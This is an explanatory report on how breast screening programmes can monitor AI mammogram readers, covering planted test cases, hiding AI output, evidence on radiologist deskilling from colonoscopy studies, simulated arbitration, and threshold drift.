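Hiding the test cases in ordinary work, as in the Boston experiment on rare cancers, avoids some of this. If the imagined centre added 100 old cases a year, half of them cancers the AI had missed, it could test its radiologists on 68 such cancers instead of 18. Readings would increase by only 0.5%, and the share of cases with cancer would rise from 0.6% to about 0.85%. The centre would also know the answers to the added cases immediately.

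Radiologists should know that the centre plants test cases, but not which cases they are. The software must withdraw each planted case before it reaches arbitration or triggers a letter to a patient. Nobody should put false AI output on a current patient's mammogram, because a radiologist who believed it could miss her cancer.

### Hiding the AI on some cases

A programme can also switch off the AI's display for a random share of real cases while the software keeps running. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can compare, with the display on and off, how often radiologists caught cancers the AI missed.

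Four Polish centres did something similar with AI that detects growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues describe how the AI switched on or off automatically according to the date. The trial did not need patients' consent, partly because the device was already approved and examinations with and without it were both routine care. England's EDITH trial will have comparable data from its clinic days without AI.

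One centre cannot learn much by hiding the AI for some women. At the imagined centre, a tenth of the women would have 12 cancers a year between them, of which the AI would have missed about two. Hiding it could also do harm, because if AI raised detection as much as in MASAI, about three fewer cancers would be found that year among the 2,000 women screened without it.

Here too, it is better to hide the AI's output on every case until arbitration, as recommended earlier for double reading. Radiologists then give an unaided opinion on every case, and no woman loses the AI's check. The software has to enforce the delay, because the AI can finish long before anyone reads the images. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI in the background at two London services, it finished a median of 18 minutes after the screen, about two days before the first person read the images.

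It also helps to hide the readers' opinions from each other. *Breast screening reporting and arbitration* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2021) recommends this as the best way to see how each reader performs. The recommendation draws on surveys of 49 British screening units and 21 interviews.

None of these comparisons can show whether months of AI use have changed how radiologists read without it. If their unaided reading has got worse, the AI will look more helpful than it is.

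### Does regular AI use reduce skill?

The best-known evidence of that danger comes from the Polish centres. Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
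| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The AI seems to help when compared with the days it was off, but not when compared with the months before it was introduced. The researchers suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI if using it makes doctors perform worse in the unaided arm.

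That concern also applies to breast screening. MASAI's radiologists read for both arms, and EDITH's may do the same. A simple check would be to compare detection in the unaided arm with the same centres' results from before the trial, though changes in which women attend could affect the comparison.

The colonoscopy study has serious weaknesses. No centre went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed could explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see more people from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), says the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would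 lose skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study also did not record how long the endoscopists spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

The results from the days with AI give some support to these objections. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection should have been lower than before both with and without AI. It was, although the difference on AI days could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any loss seems to have been among the less dangerous growths.

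A Norwegian trial with a stronger design found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
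|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, but neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did very few examinations in the last phase. The Norwegians also worked without AI for a whole phase, while in Poland its availability varied from day to day, which might affect habits differently.

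The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the finding of another colonoscopy study a reassuring signal. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched across medicine and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

No published study appears to have measured radiologists' unaided mammogram reading before and after months of AI use. The Norwegian design would suit such a study. Radiologists could read one set of old mammograms before they start using AI, then different sets of matched difficulty after six and twelve months. Colleagues at a centre without AI should read the same sets, to show how much results change with practice or time. If the programme also wants unaided reading of current cases, two people should read each one. Radiologists may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, so a good score would show that they can still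 read well alone, but not that they do so in routine work.

### Simulated arbiters and real ones

Researchers often try to avoid such work by calculating from old records how people and AI would perform together. But nobody made the decisions that a new pathway would require. If an AI flags a woman whom both original readers cleared, her case never went to arbitration, so the researchers have to assume what the arbitrator would have decided.

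Kelly and colleagues replaced one of the two readers with Google's AI on 115,973 NHS mammograms. They calculated that cancer detection would rise 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women, at services that arbitrate every recall. The first reader and the AI together found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that those two had found.

The calculation covers only the readings before arbitration. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, the same AI had a similar lead before arbitration, but after people arbitrated the cases, the detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 with the AI and 7.6 without it.

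Other simulations have the opposite bias. Where no arbitration had taken place, Sharma and colleagues used the original second reader's opinion, which always matched the first reader's in those cases. Their simulated arbiter therefore rejected every flag that only the AI had raised, so the AI could never be credited with finding a cancer that both readers had missed. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) also used the original second reader's opinion to settle disagreements, in 306,839 British cases. Cancer detection was 8.0 per 1,000 with the AI and 8.1 without it. The AI had flagged 41.2% of the interval cancers, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from old records how many of those flags would have led to an earlier diagnosis.

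Varying the arbiters' assumed skill is more informative. *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024) used 108,970 screens from Western Australia, including 20,120 unarbitrated disagreements between a radiologist and an AI. The researchers randomly assigned recall decisions to these disagreements 1,000 times, using different levels of skill for the simulated arbiters.

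If arbiters had recognised every cancer, detection would have been 7.30 per 1,000, less than 5% above the programme's actual 6.97. To be reasonably sure of any gain, arbiters who recalled all the cancers that screening had originally found also had to recall at least 63% of the interval cancers in these disagreements. If they recalled only 80% of the cancers that screening had found, they had to recall 91% of the interval cancers. They also had to recall no more than 6.5% of the healthy women to keep the programme's recall rate from rising.

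The London arbiters recalled only 27% of the interval cancers flagged in the AI arm, far short of the first target. The Stockholm arbiters recalled under 4% of the apparently healthy women whom only the AI had flagged, so they would probably have met the limit on false alarms.

Simulations based on 149,105 screening episodes in Victoria, Australia, modelled arbitration on the record of the state's real arbiters, who had recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer whose cases reached them. In these simulations, replacing one reader with AI raised sensitivity from 79.8% to 82.3%. That result is probably too optimistic, because at least one person had already noticed the cancers that the real arbiters saw.

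The Victorian simulations also varied how often people gave up their own opinion to agree with the AI. When the AI replaced a reader, it could influence only the arbiters, who could side with it in up to about 30% of disagreements before the pathway became less sensitive than ordinary double reading. Triage was more vulnerable because every reader could see the AI's output. Its sensitivity ranged from about 73%, if readers often followed the AI's mistakes, to about 83%, if they often accepted its corrections and ignored its mistakes. A programme's sensitivity therefore depends on how often its radiologists switch from a wrong opinion to a right one, or from right to wrong, after seeing the AI's output, and the programme has to measure both with real people.

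### When the threshold no longer fits

The AI's output can change even if radiologists do not. *Drift* is a change over time in the images, the way people read them or the women screened that makes an AI behave differently than it did in testing. In the evaluation by Kelly and colleagues, the AI would have recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer Hologic model.

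Drift became obvious when the AI read 9,266 new cases in London in late 2023 and early 2024, without affecting anyone's care. Its thresholds had been set using mammograms from around 2016. After about two weeks, it was flagging so many women that the thresholds had to be raised.

| Share of women each would recall | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First reader, before the change | 3.8% | 5.3% |
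| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, after the change | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The AI still ranked women by suspicion as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98, but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold flagged too many women. The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 met this target after the change, but service 2 was still more than five points above the first reader. The researchers expect new thresholds to correct moderate drift, while a large change in the images may require retraining the model.

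They used recall rates because the women's outcomes were not yet known. Recall rates give a fast warning. The imagined centre screens about 385 women a week, so a change like the one between the two Hologic machines would raise the AI's flags from about 24 a week to 42. But recall rates cannot show how many cancers a higher threshold would miss. A fall in scores is more dangerous than a rise, and would first appear as a week or two with unusually few flags.

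Radiologists' recall rate is also a valid standard only if the AI has not influenced it. In London the radiologists could not see the AI's output. If they had seen it, a drifting AI might have shifted their recall rate in the same direction, and the gap between the two rates would have looked normal. The comparison should therefore use opinions that radiologists recorded before seeing the AI's output.

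### What to watch and who should act

These problems show up at different speeds, and the people able to fix them are not always at the screening centre. A workable division would be:

| What to watch | How soon it can show a problem | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| AI flag rate, by machine and software version | Weeks | The centre stops using the output; the developer and centre reset the threshold |
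| Cases the AI could not read | Weeks | The centre gives them two human readers and reports the fault |
| Helpful and harmful switching | Months for false flags, longer for cancers | The lead radiologist changes training or when the output appears |
| Results on planted cases and unaided tests | Six to twelve months | The lead radiologist, with the national programme supplying the cases |
| AI-missed cancers that radiologists catch, and interval cancers | One to three years, with pooled data | The national programme restricts or withdraws the AI |

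The programme should decide in advance what result would trigger each action. Otherwise, a centre that has already cut its reading staff will have a strong reason to explain away a bad result. The programme also needs enough trained people to return to double reading while someone investigates.

Kelly and colleagues call for independent systems to monitor performance in real time, with central oversight. They also want regulators to use predetermined change control plans, which set out beforehand how a developer may alter an AI already in use.

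Professional guidance supports monitoring in more general terms. In their statement for five radiology societies, which has no legal force, Brady and colleagues say that users should check an AI's accuracy on their own population before introducing it and watch for drift afterwards. They want closer monitoring of systems that act without a person or keep learning in use, and warn that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or short-staffed. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy had already raised the risk of endoscopists losing skill in its 2019 guideline, according to Budzyń and colleagues, and has since published a curriculum on using AI safely, according to Pedersen and colleagues.

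The NHS is still working out its approach. Its programme requires two human readers, so replacing one with AI outside a trial would mean changing the national rules. According to ISRCTN, one of EDITH's aims is to develop a way to monitor AI after a national rollout. A service cannot calculate a switching rate unless it stores what the AI showed and what each reader decided beforehand. But when Kelly and colleagues carried out their study, the national screening software could not automatically record an AI's result, and eight of the nine services they interviewed still used paper to manage their reading.
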